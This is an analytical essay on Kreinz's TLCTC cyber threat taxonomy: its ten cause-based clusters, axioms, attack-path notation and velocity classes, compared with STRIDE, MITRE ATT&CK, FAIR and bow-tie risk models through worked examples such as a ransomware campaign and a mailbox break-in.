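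Bernhard Kreinz designed TLCTC to solve this problem. In the framework's core paper, *A Cause-Oriented Cyber Threat Taxonomy* (2026), Kreinz objects that people use "cyber threat" for the cause of a break-in, its consequences, the attacker and the attacker's methods. TLCTC calls only causes threats and sorts them by the kind of weakness the attacker exploits, so everything on the left of a bow-tie is a cause.

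### The trouble with the word "threat"

*Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023), a guide from SAFECode, an association of software companies, defines a threat as an action that someone could take against a system, usually to bad effect. According to the guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word for an event or condition that could lead to the loss of an asset. A lightning storm is therefore a threat under NIST's definition but not under SAFECode's. Kreinz counts more than 20 definitions of "cyber threat" in NIST's publications alone. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* (Launius, 2020) found several competing glossaries and no authoritative source.

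"Data breach" describes what happened to the data but not how it happened. An attacker may have read a firm's emails by using a stolen password, exploiting a flaw in the mail server, taking a laptop or manipulating an employee. A manager who hears only that breaches have doubled can't tell whether to pay for software fixes, better locks or training.

The word "ransomware" is ambiguous because people use it for a program, a crime and the resulting damage. The TLCTC repository, where Kreinz publishes the framework, divides a typical ransomware campaign into five steps. First, a phishing email fools an employee. Next, a macro, a small program inside a document, runs and steals passwords. The attacker logs in with them. The attacker then misuses Active Directory, the Windows system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers, to send a program that locks files to many machines. Finally,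 that program runs. The locked files are the outcome, which a barrier at any of the five steps might have prevented.

Some published threat lists mix causes with outcomes. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) sorts 19 attacker objectives into manipulation threats, data-related threats, and "downstream threats and impact risks". An attacker who manipulates a company's chatbot into revealing customer records, and so gets the company fined, has arguably done something in all three groups. The grouping is a reasonable way to make the objectives easier to navigate, but it would be a poor basis for counting attacks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), in its 2023 lexicon update, identified "insider threat", "phishing", "ransomware" and "zero-day vulnerability" as terms that the changing threat landscape had made significant. These are a kind of person, a trick,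 a kind of program and a kind of flaw. Mixing them is harmless in a glossary but would do harm in a risk register.

Separating causes from outcomes is an old idea. Launius explains that NIST's guidance on risk assessment already distinguishes the source of a threat from the event it causes and the loss that follows. CTOvision describes a 1998 scheme in which attackers use tools to exploit vulnerabilities and act against a target, achieving an unauthorised result that meets an objective. Kreinz claims only to be the first to classify threats by the generic vulnerability alone. The claim is plausible, because vulnerabilities are just one of seven columns in the 1998 scheme.

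### Versions and clusters

Kreinz has revised the framework several times. A long handbook for practitioners has "v2.0" in its file name, although its content belongs to version 2.1. Kreinz posted version 2.3 as a preprint on the research archive Zenodo on 10 June 2026. It consolidated 2.1 without adding any clusters, axioms or rules. The latest version, 2.4, is also from 2026. The TLCTC repository keeps the 2.3 definitions unchanged beside the 2.4 ones, so an analyst can still look up what an older classification meant.

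These revisions all apply to a list of ten clusters, each with one generic vulnerability. The table describes the vulnerabilities in simpler words and adds examples from the bookkeeper's firm.

| Cluster | Generic vulnerability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| #1 Abuse of Functions | The trust, scope and complexity that designers build into software functions and settings | An intruder sets the mailbox to forward every letter to an outside address |
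| #2 Exploiting Server | Coding mistakes in software that acts as a server | A malformed request makes the mail server reveal its stored passwords |
| #3 Exploiting Client | Coding mistakes in software that acts as a client | A malformed picture takes over the bookkeeper's mail program |
| #4 Identity Theft | A login that does not tie a credential firmly enough to its rightful holder | A stranger logs in with the bookkeeper's password |
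| #5 Man in the Middle | Too little control over the path that messages travel | Someone who controls a café's wireless network alters an invoice on its way |
| #6 Flooding Attack | The finite capacity of every component | A million junk messages fill the mailbox |
| #7 Malware | The ability of computers, by design, to run code from outside | A macro in an attached spreadsheet runs |
| #8 Physical Attack | Physical access to equipment, and the physical properties of its signals | A thief takes the office laptop |
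| #9 Social Engineering | People's openness to influence | A caller posing as the bank gets the bookkeeper to read out a code |
| #10 Supply Chain Attack | Trust in other companies' components and updates | The firm installs an accounting update that criminals have altered |

A firm cannot remove most of these generic vulnerabilities the way it can patch a specific flaw. Every server has limited capacity, and a computer that refused all outside code would be of little use. Because these weaknesses persist, Kreinz felt able to freeze the list. A new attack technique usually exploits an old weakness in a new way, so it goes into a catalogue of sub-clusters that can still grow beneath the ten fixed clusters.

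Kreinz intends the ten clusters for directors and risk managers, and the catalogue and other technical lists for the people who run the defences. Launius had recommended a similar structure, with at most ten categories at the top and more specific terms underneath. One of the lists Launius examined, the attack-pattern catalogue CAPEC, had 508 entries, far too many to present to a board.

### The axioms

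Kreinz's ten axioms limit how an analyst may use the clusters. Several of them exclude things that are not threats, such as outcomes and actors. "Data breach" cannot be a cluster because it is an outcome. Security companies call a skilled group that stays inside a network for months an "advanced persistent threat", but the group is an actor and might use any of the ten clusters. A firm defending itself needs to know which one before it can choose a barrier.

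A failed control isn't a threat either. When a patch is missing, the threat is the exploitation of the flaw that the patch would have repaired. The missing patch itself is a gap in one of the bow-tie's barriers. By these axioms, none of the causes on the US Coast Guard's early bow-ties (hacktivists, technical errors and insiders) would qualify as a threat.

Excluding actors has a drawback, since the number of attempts a firm can expect depends heavily on who wants its data. Kreinz therefore records actors separately. A tool in the TLCTC repository profiles 573 actors by the clusters they use. Experts scored 59 of them and a program scored the other 514, so most of the profiles are rough.

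Two further axioms govern how to sort what remains. Each attack step exploits one generic vulnerability and goes into one cluster, and the vulnerability the attacker targets first determines which cluster. Suppose someone sends the mail server a single malformed message that makes it use up its memory and stop. The attacker targeted a coding mistake, so the step is #2, even though the result looks like a flood. If the attacker had sent a million ordinary messages instead, it would be #6. The bookkeeper loses access to the mail in both cases, so a list organised by outcome would put the two together, although only the first can be fixed with a patch.

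Another axiom rules out separate clusters for particular industries or kinds of equipment. The hackers who used a weak password to open the gates at Lake Risevatnet took a #4 step, as did the thief in the bookkeeper's mailbox. The results were very different, but TLCTC classes that difference under consequences. The other axioms treat all networked software as clients and servers, allow sub-threats within a cluster, link steps into an attack path that includes the time between them, and separate the theft of a credential from its use.

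### Running code and using passwords

TLCTC has 16 classification rules in addition to its axioms. The most demanding one covers foreign code, which is code the attacker has brought in. Whenever such code runs, the analyst must record a #7 step at that moment, regardless of what allowed it to run. Kreinz gives the example of a 2017 flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites. Exploiting the flaw is #2. If the attacker uses it to run a program on the server, the path is #2 followed by #7.

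The extra step shows where a second barrier could go. A firm that is late with its repairs may still stop the attack if its server runs only approved programs. An analyst who recorded the whole attack as #2 would see only the need for a faster repair.

The rule also separates misusing software from running code on it. An intruder who changes the bank details on an invoice through the normal form has altered data without running any code, so the step is #1. If the intruder uses a legitimate administrative feature to start a program on other machines, the sequence is #1 followed by #7. The distinction is finer when the intruder types commands into a tool that came with the computer. Kreinz counts attacker-controlled commands as foreign code when an interpreter, a program that carries out written instructions, executes them. Deleting an archive through a menu would therefore be #1, while deleting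 it with a short script would include #7, even if the intruder had the same permissions and did the same damage.

The rule for credentials splits what most people call "a stolen password" into two steps. The first step is getting the password, and its cluster depends on how the attacker did it. It is #9 if the bookkeeper typed the password into a fake page, #5 if someone intercepted it on the way, and #2 if a flaw in a server exposed it. The second step, using the password to log in, is always #4.

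In the original break-in at the bookkeeper's firm, the password came from an online shop. If the thieves got it through a flaw in the shop's website, the path is #2 at the shop and #4 at the firm. The firm could not have prevented the #2 step by securing its own servers, but it could have required more than a password to log in, which is the control that the generic vulnerability of #4 points to. A firm that filed every password theft under "identity theft" would miss this, and might buy phishing training even though the password was stolen from another company's database.

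### One intrusion in STRIDE, ATT&CK and TLCTC

Two older schemes are much better known. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s, lists six things that can go wrong: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Designers check each part of their system plan for which of the six could happen to it. Each category corresponds to a security property that the attacker violates. The online guide *Threat Models* pairs each category with typical controls, such as encryption for information disclosure.

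MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what real attackers have done. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, began it in 2013. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tactic is the attacker's goal at some point in the attack, a technique is a way of reaching that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques.

The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* describes a May 2024 intrusion that lasted nearly two months. A user opened a JavaScript file that posed as a tax form. The file fetched an installer, which put the attack tool Brute Ratel on the machine and ran it through rundll32, a program that comes with Windows. Brute Ratel then hid a second malicious program, Latrodectus, inside the process that displays the Windows desktop. Latrodectus fetched a module for stealing data, and about an hour after the first click the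 intruder began surveying the network with ordinary Windows commands.

The table applies each scheme's definitions to these events. The sorting is an illustration, and comes from neither The DFIR Report nor Kreinz.

| Event | TLCTC | ATT&CK | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| User opens a script posing as a tax form | #9, then #7 | User Execution: Malicious File | Spoofing, then elevation of privilege |
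| Windows' own program runs Brute Ratel | #7, perhaps with #1 before it | System Binary Proxy Execution: Rundll32 | Nothing new |
| Brute Ratel hides Latrodectus in another process | #7 | Process Injection | Tampering |
| Latrodectus fetches a stealing module | #7 once the module runs | Ingress Tool Transfer | Information disclosure, if it succeeds |
| Intruder surveys the network | #1 or #7, depending on how the commands run | Several techniques under Discovery | Information disclosure |

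ATT&CK gives by far the most detail. A defender who wants to catch the next such intrusion needs to know about rundll32 and process injection, which "#7" repeated four times doesn't identify. ATT&CK also links the event to other cases. MITRE's *User Execution*, the entry for this first step, lists groups and programs that have relied on it, such as Bad Rabbit, which victims installed because it looked like a Flash installer. Research on ATT&CK reflects this strength. Of the 417 papers Jiang and colleagues reviewed, 126 dealt with threat intelligence and 73 with hunting for intruders, but only 43 with risk assessment.

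STRIDE is used on systems that nobody has attacked yet, so its poor fit with this incident shouldn't count much against it. It would have been more useful to someone designing the email system and asking how a stranger might pose as the tax office. However, its categories are closer to effects than to causes. "Information disclosure", for example, means a loss of confidentiality, which Kreinz would put on the right of the bow-tie, among the consequences.

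Of the three, TLCTC describes this attack in the least detail but summarises it best for someone who sets a budget. The intrusion depended on one person's mistaken trust and on a computer that would run whatever that person opened. A firm that sorts fifty incidents this way can see whether most of them begin with #9 or with #2. In ATT&CK, the same fifty incidents might produce several hundred techniques, and the tactics that group those techniques can also change. Hive Security's *Threat Intelligence* reports that version 19, from April 2026, split the tactic "Defense Evasion" in two, so a chart of incidents by tactic would have a break that year.

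An organisation can use more than one scheme. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (2024) describes how to add ATT&CK to STRIDE or attack trees, and Kreinz presents TLCTC as a layer above such schemes, not a replacement for them.

### Overlaps and gaps

Kreinz claims that the clusters neither overlap nor leave gaps. CTOvision's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* lists mutually exclusive classes among the tests of a good taxonomy. But an axiom that each step has one cluster only requires each analyst to choose one, and can't ensure that they all choose the same one.

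The generic vulnerabilities overlap. Running code is something software does by design, so #7 could be a special case of #1. Clusters #2 and #3 both concern coding mistakes and differ only in the role of the software. The classification rules separate these clusters, which is reasonable, but the separation holds only for someone who knows the rules and applies them correctly.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose an intruder finds an administration page that requires no password. If a programmer forgot to include the password check, the step is #2, because the server has a coding mistake. If an administrator switched the check off, the step is #1, because the software works as built and the setting is at fault. The intruder does the same thing either way, and an investigator outside the company may be unable to tell which happened.

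Database attacks can be similarly hard to classify. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a form meant for a name or an address, and a flaw lets the database run them. The TLCTC repository lists a password theft carried out this way as #2. Yet the definition of #7 includes attacker-controlled commands that an interpreter executes, and a database is a sort of interpreter. An analyst who had read only the definitions could reasonably classify the same theft as #2 followed by #7.

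Analysts may also disagree about how many steps there are, for example whether reading the letters is a separate #1 step (abuse of functions) once a stranger has logged in as the bookkeeper. Kreinz's short examples differ on this. In the one modelled on the SolarWinds attack, in which companies installed a tampered update, an abuse of functions comes between the login and the loss of confidentiality. In one about phishing by text message, the loss follows the login directly. A difference between the two scenarios may justify this, but the examples don't describe one.

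*Threat Modeling Generation Taxonomy*, by the developer tmart234, argues that supply-chain threats, which are cluster #10, need no category of their own. A tampered update does cause its damage by running code, which #7 already covers. But Kreinz places #10 at the moment when the firm accepts something from a third party as trustworthy. This seems worth keeping, because the firm can put a barrier there (checking the supplier or delaying the update) that has nothing to do with malware. It also gives analysts a workable boundary. A tampered software package that the firm chooses to install is #10, but a fraudulent text message is not, because the phone company only carries it.

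Bell's doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton identified 19 threat types, compared with TLCTC's ten clusters. Bell used a language model to describe each entry in a public list of software weaknesses by 12 attributes, then grouped the descriptions by topic and merged similar groups. The five attributes that best characterised a threat included the vulnerability, which gives Kreinz some support, but also the technical impact, which Kreinz excludes. Bell's result doesn't refute Kreinz's because the two lists have different starting points, but it does suggest that having ten clusters reflects a choice about how finely to divide attacks.

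The most obvious gap is accidents. A burst pipe in the server room can destroy the firm's archive just as an intruder can, but #8 covers only unauthorised physical interference. No cluster covers an employee who deletes the archive by mistake, either. Launius thought a comprehensive taxonomy had to include human error and environmental events, because managers have to weigh them against attacks. TLCTC classifies only attacks, so "no gaps" can only mean no gaps among attacks. A firm that uses the ten clusters as the left side of its bow-tie has to add accidents separately.

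The claim is easier to defend for attacks, mainly because #1 is so broad. An employee who copies the customer list using access that the firm granted has not exploited a coding mistake, stolen an identity or run foreign code. That leaves #1, which covers almost any misuse of working software. Because of this breadth, classifying an attack as #1 gives less information about it than classifying it as #6.

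### Mapping the clusters to other catalogues

Kreinz has also mapped the clusters to lists that security teams already use. One mapping covers 698 techniques in the Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which deals with ordinary company networks. The security company Glexia counts 697 techniques and sub-techniques there, so the mapping covers more or less the whole catalogue. A second mapping covers 985 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of the types of mistakes that make software vulnerable.

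Kreinz describes the ATT&CK mapping as AI-generated and the CWE mapping as AI-assisted, and labels both experimental. Each entry includes a rationale so that readers can check it, and the CWE entries also have a confidence rating.

Many techniques are easy to map. Logging in with a valid account is #4, and a phishing email with an attachment is #9, with a separate #7 when the attachment runs. Others are ambiguous, such as the ATT&CK technique for using a command interpreter, which can be #7 alone or #1 followed by #7, depending on whether the attacker reached the interpreter through a legitimate tool. CWE entries are ambiguous because they describe a mistake but not where it is, and the TLCTC category depends on the location. The same error in reading a file is #2 in a mail server and #3 in a user's mail program. For such cases, a companion tool that sorts the findings of code scanners assigns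 the category based on the file's location in the project, a guess that will usually be right.

A third mapping builds on the first. Sigma is a public collection of rules for detecting attacks, and most of its rules carry ATT&CK labels. A program looked up those labels in the ATT&CK mapping to derive clusters for 3,132 rules, marking each as settled, ambiguous or unmapped. An error in mapping one technique therefore passes to every rule with that label. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, a 2026 project on matching published software flaws to attack techniques, avoided a chain of lookup tables for a similar reason and instead uses a classifier trained on 1,207 flaws that experts had labeled.

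When a Sigma rule fits several clusters, the mapping program takes the one with the lowest number as the rule's primary cluster. A security team that charts its coverage by primary cluster will therefore overestimate its protection against abuse of functions (#1) and underestimate its protection against supply-chain attacks (#10). Counting every cluster that a rule fits would avoid this.

AI can be a good way to fill in a thousand entries, but someone has to check a sample. Alec Summers, who leads the CWE project at MITRE, makes this point about CWE labels in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026). Automated tools speed up labelling, but those trained on poor examples can reinforce bad patterns. The developers of that classifier could measure its errors against the 1,207 expert-labelled flaws. Kreinz appears to have published no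 such reference set for the TLCTC mappings, so the error rate among the 698 or the 985 is unknown.

### Whether analysts agree

In the core paper, Kreinz says the classification rules keep assignments reproducible. The direct test would be to have several analysts independently classify the same incident reports, then compare their answers. No such test or outside review of TLCTC seems to have appeared by December 2026.

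Corona-Fraga and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, in which two analysts independently matched four groups of incident reports to the parts of the researchers' likelihood indicator. The analysts disagreed on one group, which one matched to exposure and the other to traceability. The researchers chose traceability under a rule they had set beforehand, because 19 of the group's 30 most typical terms fit it. Four groups are too few to establish much, but readers can at least see where the analysts disagreed and how the researchers settled it.

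A test of TLCTC would have to allow for lucky agreement, since some clusters are much more common than others. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of steps on which two analysts agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each analyst puts 40% of the steps in #7 and 20% each in #1, #4 and #9. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28% of them. If the analysts actually agree on 82%, kappa is 0.54/0.72 = 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

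Kappa applies only when analysts classify the same list of steps, but two people may divide one incident differently. They may disagree, for example, about whether reading the letters is a separate step. A fair test would therefore first measure how often analysts identify the same steps, and then how often they assign those steps to the same cluster. It should also include people who have only the published rules, because Kreinz's own classifications can't show whether other people would classify the steps the same way.

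*Rethinking Cybersecurity Ontology Evaluation and Classification* (2025) proposes judging the credibility of such schemes partly by their alignment with industry standards, validation by independent practitioners and demonstrable adoption. TLCTC does well on alignment, with mappings to ATT&CK, CWE and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but its rivals have mappings too. The threat taxonomy of CRF (2025), maintained since 2015, covers many of the best-known threat models. On adoption, Kreinz offers add-ons for several commercial security products, which make the clusters easier to use but aren't evidence that anyone uses them. TLCTC lacks independent validation, which would take little work. Its repository contains analyses of 50 incidents, many well documented elsewhere, and a few analysts who had not seen those analyses could classify the same incidents in a week or two.

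## The central event and the losses in TLCTC

The ten clusters occupy only the left side of Kreinz's bow-tie. In the TLCTC diagram, they lead to a central event labelled "Loss of Control / System Compromise". On the right side, this event leads first to data risk events, which are losses of confidentiality, integrity, availability or accessibility, and then to business harm. At the bookkeeper's firm, the stranger's login is the compromise and the copying of the letters is the data risk event. The business harm occurs when a client reads the letters online and leaves.

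### Why data losses have their own stage

A compromise does not always lead to a data loss. If an alarm closes the session before the stranger opens a letter, the firm has lost control of the mailbox for a minute but has lost no data. If the firm recorded only data losses, it would miss this break-in and would not learn that its login controls had failed. Recording only compromises would give the break-in the same weight as the theft of two years of letters.

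Likewise, the same data loss can cause very different amounts of business harm. A leaked mailbox could ruin a divorce lawyer but do little harm to a plumber. The firm can also limit the harm after a leak, for example by warning clients to ignore invoices with new bank details. That barrier belongs between the data loss and the business harm, so a diagram that combines the two in a single "costly data breach" box can't show it.

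Separate records would also make crime statistics easier to interpret. Ransomware gangs name victims on leak sites, and Google Cloud reports that posts there rose almost 50% in 2025 to a record. But a post may not reveal whether the gang locked the victim's files or only stole copies, so counting every post as ransomware mixes losses of confidentiality with losses of access. The count also leaves out most victims who paid, because gangs typically post only those who refuse to start or finish negotiations.

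Not every case fits the sequence from compromise to data loss to business harm, though. After the alarm closes the session, the firm may still pay its IT contractor for three days of checking, which is a business cost with no data loss before it. At Lake Risevatnet, where hackers opened a dam's gates, an analyst could record the changed gate settings as a loss of integrity, but the released water mattered far more.

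### Accessibility and availability

Most security guidance treats access as part of availability. OWASP's *Loss of Availability*, a guide to industrial systems, defines availability as "being accessible and usable upon demand by an authorized entity". Kreinz separates the two in TLCTC. Loss of availability means that the data is gone or nobody can reach the infrastructure, while loss of accessibility means that the data is still there but unusable, as when ransomware has encrypted it.

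The difference affects what the firm should do next. If criminals have encrypted the archive, the firm should keep the encrypted files even without a backup, because a key may turn up later, but a key will not help if they have deleted the archive. A bookkeeper who reports only that "the archive is unavailable" leaves the contractor to find out whether it was encrypted or deleted.

Kreinz's boundary is less natural for a mail server flooded with traffic. Its messages are intact, so in ordinary speech the data is present but unusable, yet TLCTC counts this as a loss of availability because nobody can reach the server. Availability therefore still covers both a deleted archive, which the firm must restore, and an undamaged server that will work again once the flood stops. Three categories (locked, gone and unreachable) would better match the response each loss needs. The framework's notation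 is also inconsistent, since the bow-tie drawing lists only C, I and A while the ransomware example adds Ac for accessibility.

### Where the NIST functions go

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to organising security work, has six functions, and TLCTC places each one on the bow-tie. The examples in the table are for a stolen password at the bookkeeper's firm.

| Function | Position | Example |
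|---|---|---|
| Govern | Over the whole diagram | The owner decides who may have which accounts |
| Identify | Before the central event | The firm lists every account that can open the mailbox |
| Protect | Before the central event | Each login needs approval by phone |
| Detect | At the central event | An alarm reports a login from an unfamiliar country |
| Respond | After the central event | The contractor closes the session and changes the password |
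| Recover | After the central event | The firm restores deleted letters from a backup |

Kreinz combines the six functions with the ten clusters in a matrix of 60 cells. The table above is roughly the row for #4, identity theft. A firm that fills in its own matrix can see, for instance, that it has four ways to prevent malware and none to recover from it.

Putting detection at the central event is the weakest part of this scheme. A mail filter has to detect a phishing email before anyone loses control, and the CCPS handbook says that every active barrier detects, decides and acts, wherever it is in the bow-tie. The international standard ISO 27002 is more flexible. *Enabling Protection Against Data Exfiltration* (2023) explains that the standard's 2022 edition tags controls as preventive, detective or corrective, with separate tags for the security property they protect and the NIST function.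 Kreinz's placement works as a reminder that someone must notice when control is lost, but using it to classify controls would put the mail filter in the wrong place.

### Reading an attack path

Kreinz writes an attack as a line of cluster numbers joined by arrows. The symbol Δt gives the time between two steps, and a tag beginning with DRE (data risk event) lists the losses. The TLCTC path for a typical ransomware campaign, without its note on where the attack enters the organisation, is:

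`#9 →[Δt=24h] #7 →[Δt=5m] #4 →[Δt=15m] #1 → #7 + [DRE: Ac]`

The numbers stand for the phishing email (#9), the macro that steals a password (#7), the login (#4), the misuse of Active Directory (#1) and the program that locks the files (#7). The employee opens the attachment 24 hours after the email arrives. The attacker logs in five minutes after the macro runs, then spends 15 minutes moving through the network before misusing Active Directory. The tag Ac means that the organisation can no longer use its files.

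In the full version, a note between double bars after #9 shows that the attack crossed from outside into the organisation. Similar notes can name a carrier, such as the phone company that relays a fraudulent text message, or mark a crossing inside one machine, such as the move from ordinary user to administrator. A plus sign joins steps that happen in parallel. Investigators can write a question mark for a step they cannot yet classify and an ellipsis for an unknown number of steps.

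The last arrow in the ransomware path has no interval, so a reader cannot tell how long the organisation had to stop the locking program once the attacker started sending it out. The path also records no loss of confidentiality, although the attacker learned a secret password. An analyst could reasonably add a C to the first #7, and would then count two losses instead of one.

### Which controls can act in time

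A control that takes two hours to respond cannot stop an attack that moves to its next step in five minutes. Kreinz therefore sorts the intervals between attack steps into four velocity classes and matches each class to a kind of defence.

| Class | Interval | Suitable defence in TLCTC |
|---|---|---|
| VC-1 | Days to months | Keeping logs and searching them for intruders |
| VC-2 | Hours | Analysts who read alerts and follow a guide |
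| VC-3 | Minutes | Automated containment, prepared in advance |
| VC-4 | Seconds or less | Limits and isolation built into the system |

In the ransomware example, 20 minutes pass between the macro and the misuse of Active Directory. If the firm's contractor checks for alerts every two hours, it may see the warning about the macro 100 minutes too late. A program that disconnects a suspicious computer within a minute would be fast enough even to stop the attacker from using the stolen password.

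However, comparing a control with one interval at a time can be misleading, because the control can use all the time between the alert and the step it has to stop. Suppose an analyst needs 18 minutes from the first alert to disconnect the computer and block the account. The alert comes when the macro runs, and the attacker misuses Active Directory 20 minutes later. The analyst therefore finishes two minutes before the misuse, even though 18 minutes is longer than both the five-minute interval and the 15-minute one.

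The intervals also differ from one attack to the next. Kreinz's collection of incidents includes a four-minute intrusion at a law firm and an espionage campaign that lasted years. Even in the ransomware example, the 24 hours depend on when the employee opens the email. A firm that plans around a typical interval will be too slow for the faster half of its attackers, so it should plan around a short one.

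An attack's speed matters less for controls that are already in place. An attacker with a stolen password still has to wait for the bookkeeper's approval, however fast the earlier steps were, and last night's backup is as useful after a quick attack as after a slow one.

### A flood with no break-in

When a million junk messages overwhelm the mail server, nobody has logged in or run any code, so "system compromise" describes the event poorly. "Loss of control" is better, since the firm no longer decides how to use its server's capacity, but the loss of control and the loss of service can be almost the same event.

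TLCTC resolves this by cause. The attacker exploited finite capacity, so the step is #6, and the outage is a loss of availability. The path is therefore `#6 + [DRE: A]`. MITRE's entry for flooding in its catalogue of attack patterns similarly names availability as the violated property and resource consumption as a technical impact, with no compromise in between.

Whether a separate central event is useful depends on the size of the flood. Suppose the server can process 100 messages a second and hold 30,000 in a queue. If 150 arrive every second, the queue grows by 50 a second and takes ten minutes to fill. The firm loses control of the load at the start, but the server rejects no messages until the queue is full. In the meantime, the contractor could block the senders or add a second server. If 10,000 messages arrive every second, the queue fills in about three seconds, and only a limit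 set up beforehand will help.

Even in the slow case, the boundary between the overload and the outage is unclear. Just before the queue fills, each letter arrives five minutes late, which some users would already call a loss of service, so an analyst drawing the bow-tie has to decide how much delay counts as a loss. For a large flood, it is simpler to treat the overload and the outage as one event.

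### An intrusion with several compromises

Suppose a caller tricks the bookkeeper into revealing a password. The intruder logs in and reads the mail, changes the bank details on an invoice through the normal form, and finally runs a program that locks the firm's files. An analyst could write this as:

`#9 → #4 + [DRE: C] → #1 + [DRE: I] → #7 + [DRE: Ac]`

Kreinz handles long intrusions by keeping every attack step on the cause side of the bow-tie, however late it comes. The analyst attaches each loss to the step that produced it. This gives a compact record of what happened and in what order, which an ordinary bow-tie can't provide.

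But the path has no symbol for the central event, so it doesn't show when the firm lost control. In the ransomware example, the attacker already controlled one computer when the macro ran, and three more attack steps followed. Approving logins by phone acts after that compromise, so it is a mitigating barrier if that computer is at the centre of the bow-tie. It is preventive, and belongs under Protect, if Active Directory is at the centre instead. The coal-mine accident raised the same difficulty, and here two teams with identical defences could fill in the 60-cell matrix differently as a result.

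The boundary notes offer a partial solution. An analyst could treat each crossing, from one organisation to another or from user to administrator, as a new loss of control with its own bow-tie, much as CHASE does with network zones. The firm would still have to choose which crossings to model this way.

A harder case is a known loss with an unknown cause. A firm may find its customer list on a leak site and not know how it was stolen. TLCTC does not allow analysts to attach a loss to an unresolved step. If they have any evidence for a cluster, they can use it and mark it as low-confidence. They must add a written note to every unresolved step. The rule keeps the records consistent, but it may encourage analysts to guess a cause so that they can attach the loss to it.

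### Losses that spread without an attacker

Kreinz's arrows join attack steps, but a loss can also spread without further attack steps. Surridge, Senior and Guthrie (2025), in *Cybersecurity*, distinguish attack paths, in which each step gives an attacker the means to take the next, from secondary effect cascades, in which one failure causes another because parts of the system depend on each other.

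The three University of Southampton researchers illustrate this with a server that people reach over the internet through a router and a local network. Six of the seven threats form an attack path. A legitimate user turns out to be untrustworthy, gets onto the internet from a client device, gains access to the router, then the local network and then the server, and crashes it. An outsider who is already on the internet can skip the first two steps. The seventh threat, that legitimate users can't reach the crashed server, doesn't require an attacker to do anything.

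Removing the intruder ends the attack path but doesn't necessarily stop a cascade. If the payroll program depends on the crashed server, employees may go unpaid long after the intruder has left, so the firm needs a spare server or a way to pay people by hand. Defenders can also start a cascade. Surridge and colleagues note that disabling a component protects it from attack but makes it unavailable, and this loss spreads to whatever depends on it. A TLCTC path can record the attack that led the contractor to unplug the mail server, but the unplugging is not an attack step.

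Their model also handles two of the cases above. A stolen password can be both an effect of phishing and a cause of the later login, so the model needs no strict division between the left and right sides of the bow-tie. Overload is a different condition from loss of availability, so a flood has overload as a middle stage. For instance, lowering a busy program's priority can protect the computer it runs on while making the program unavailable.

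The model joins causes with the same AND and OR logic as a fault tree, which shows that losses of availability and integrity can spread differently. Suppose the payroll program gets records of hours worked from two sources and can run with either. If each source is missing on 10% of days, independently, both are missing on only 1%. But if the program combines the two and cannot detect bad figures, an error in either one makes the result wrong. If each source has errors on 10% of days, independently, payroll is wrong on 19% of days, so adding the second source improves availability but worsens integrity.

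Surridge and colleagues' software, Spyderisk, uses grades such as low, medium and high because reliable probabilities are hard to get. It takes the lower grade for AND and the higher for OR. This is quick to calculate, but if each source has a medium chance of being missing, the chance that both are missing also comes out as medium, so the result doesn't reflect the benefit of having a spare.

### Loss events in FAIR

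Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating cyber risk in monetary terms. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* standard, which defines FAIR's terms, calls any action against an asset a threat event. If the action breaches or impairs the asset, it is also a loss event. A technician who trips over a server's power cord has caused a threat event, but a loss event occurs only if the cord comes out.

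FAIR and TLCTC define "threat" and "vulnerability" differently. A FAIR threat can be a criminal, a storm or a mistake, so it includes the actors and accidents that Kreinz leaves out. Vulnerability in FAIR is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event, whereas a generic vulnerability in TLCTC is a kind of weakness. The FAIR probability depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the controls.

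The frequency of loss events is the frequency of threat events multiplied by vulnerability. For phishing at the bookkeeper's firm, this gives 0.24 break-ins a year, the same as the barrier calculation. FAIR then divides the cost into primary loss, which comes directly from the event, and secondary loss, which comes from other people's reactions to it. Suppose each break-in costs $10,000 in lost work and repairs and has a 30% chance of provoking a reaction from clients or regulators, at an average cost of $40,000. The expected cost of a break-in is $10,000 + 0.3 × $40,000 = $22,000. At 0.24 break-ins a year, the expected annual cost is $5,280. The Open Group asks for a range of losses instead of single figures like these, because most losses are small and a few are enormous.

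FAIR's concept of secondary loss describes business harm in more detail than TLCTC's single stage. In the standard's example, a payment company suffers a breach and pays to recover from it. Customers who then suffer fraud may sue, and FAIR classifies them as new threat agents acting against the company's money. The company might offer them credit monitoring to limit the damage. FAIR sorts such costs into six forms: lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damaged reputation.

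On the bow-tie, a loss event roughly combines Kreinz's central event with the first data risk event. This works for a flood, where the two events are hard to separate anyway. It is less helpful for a login that the firm catches in time, because the analyst must decide whether a brief intrusion in which no letters were stolen has impaired the mailbox or created a liability.

In a long attack, the loss event depends on what the analyst chooses to count. Kerkdijk, Tesink and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-Based Prioritization of Cybersecurity Threats*, define it as the successful completion of a whole campaign. They used this definition to rank threats to Dutch banks. In a trial with two fictitious banks, the LockerGoga ransomware scored higher for a small local bank and the Emotet malware for an international one, though the differences were small. One score per campaign is practical for ranking,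 but it doesn't show the step at which a defence would have worked.

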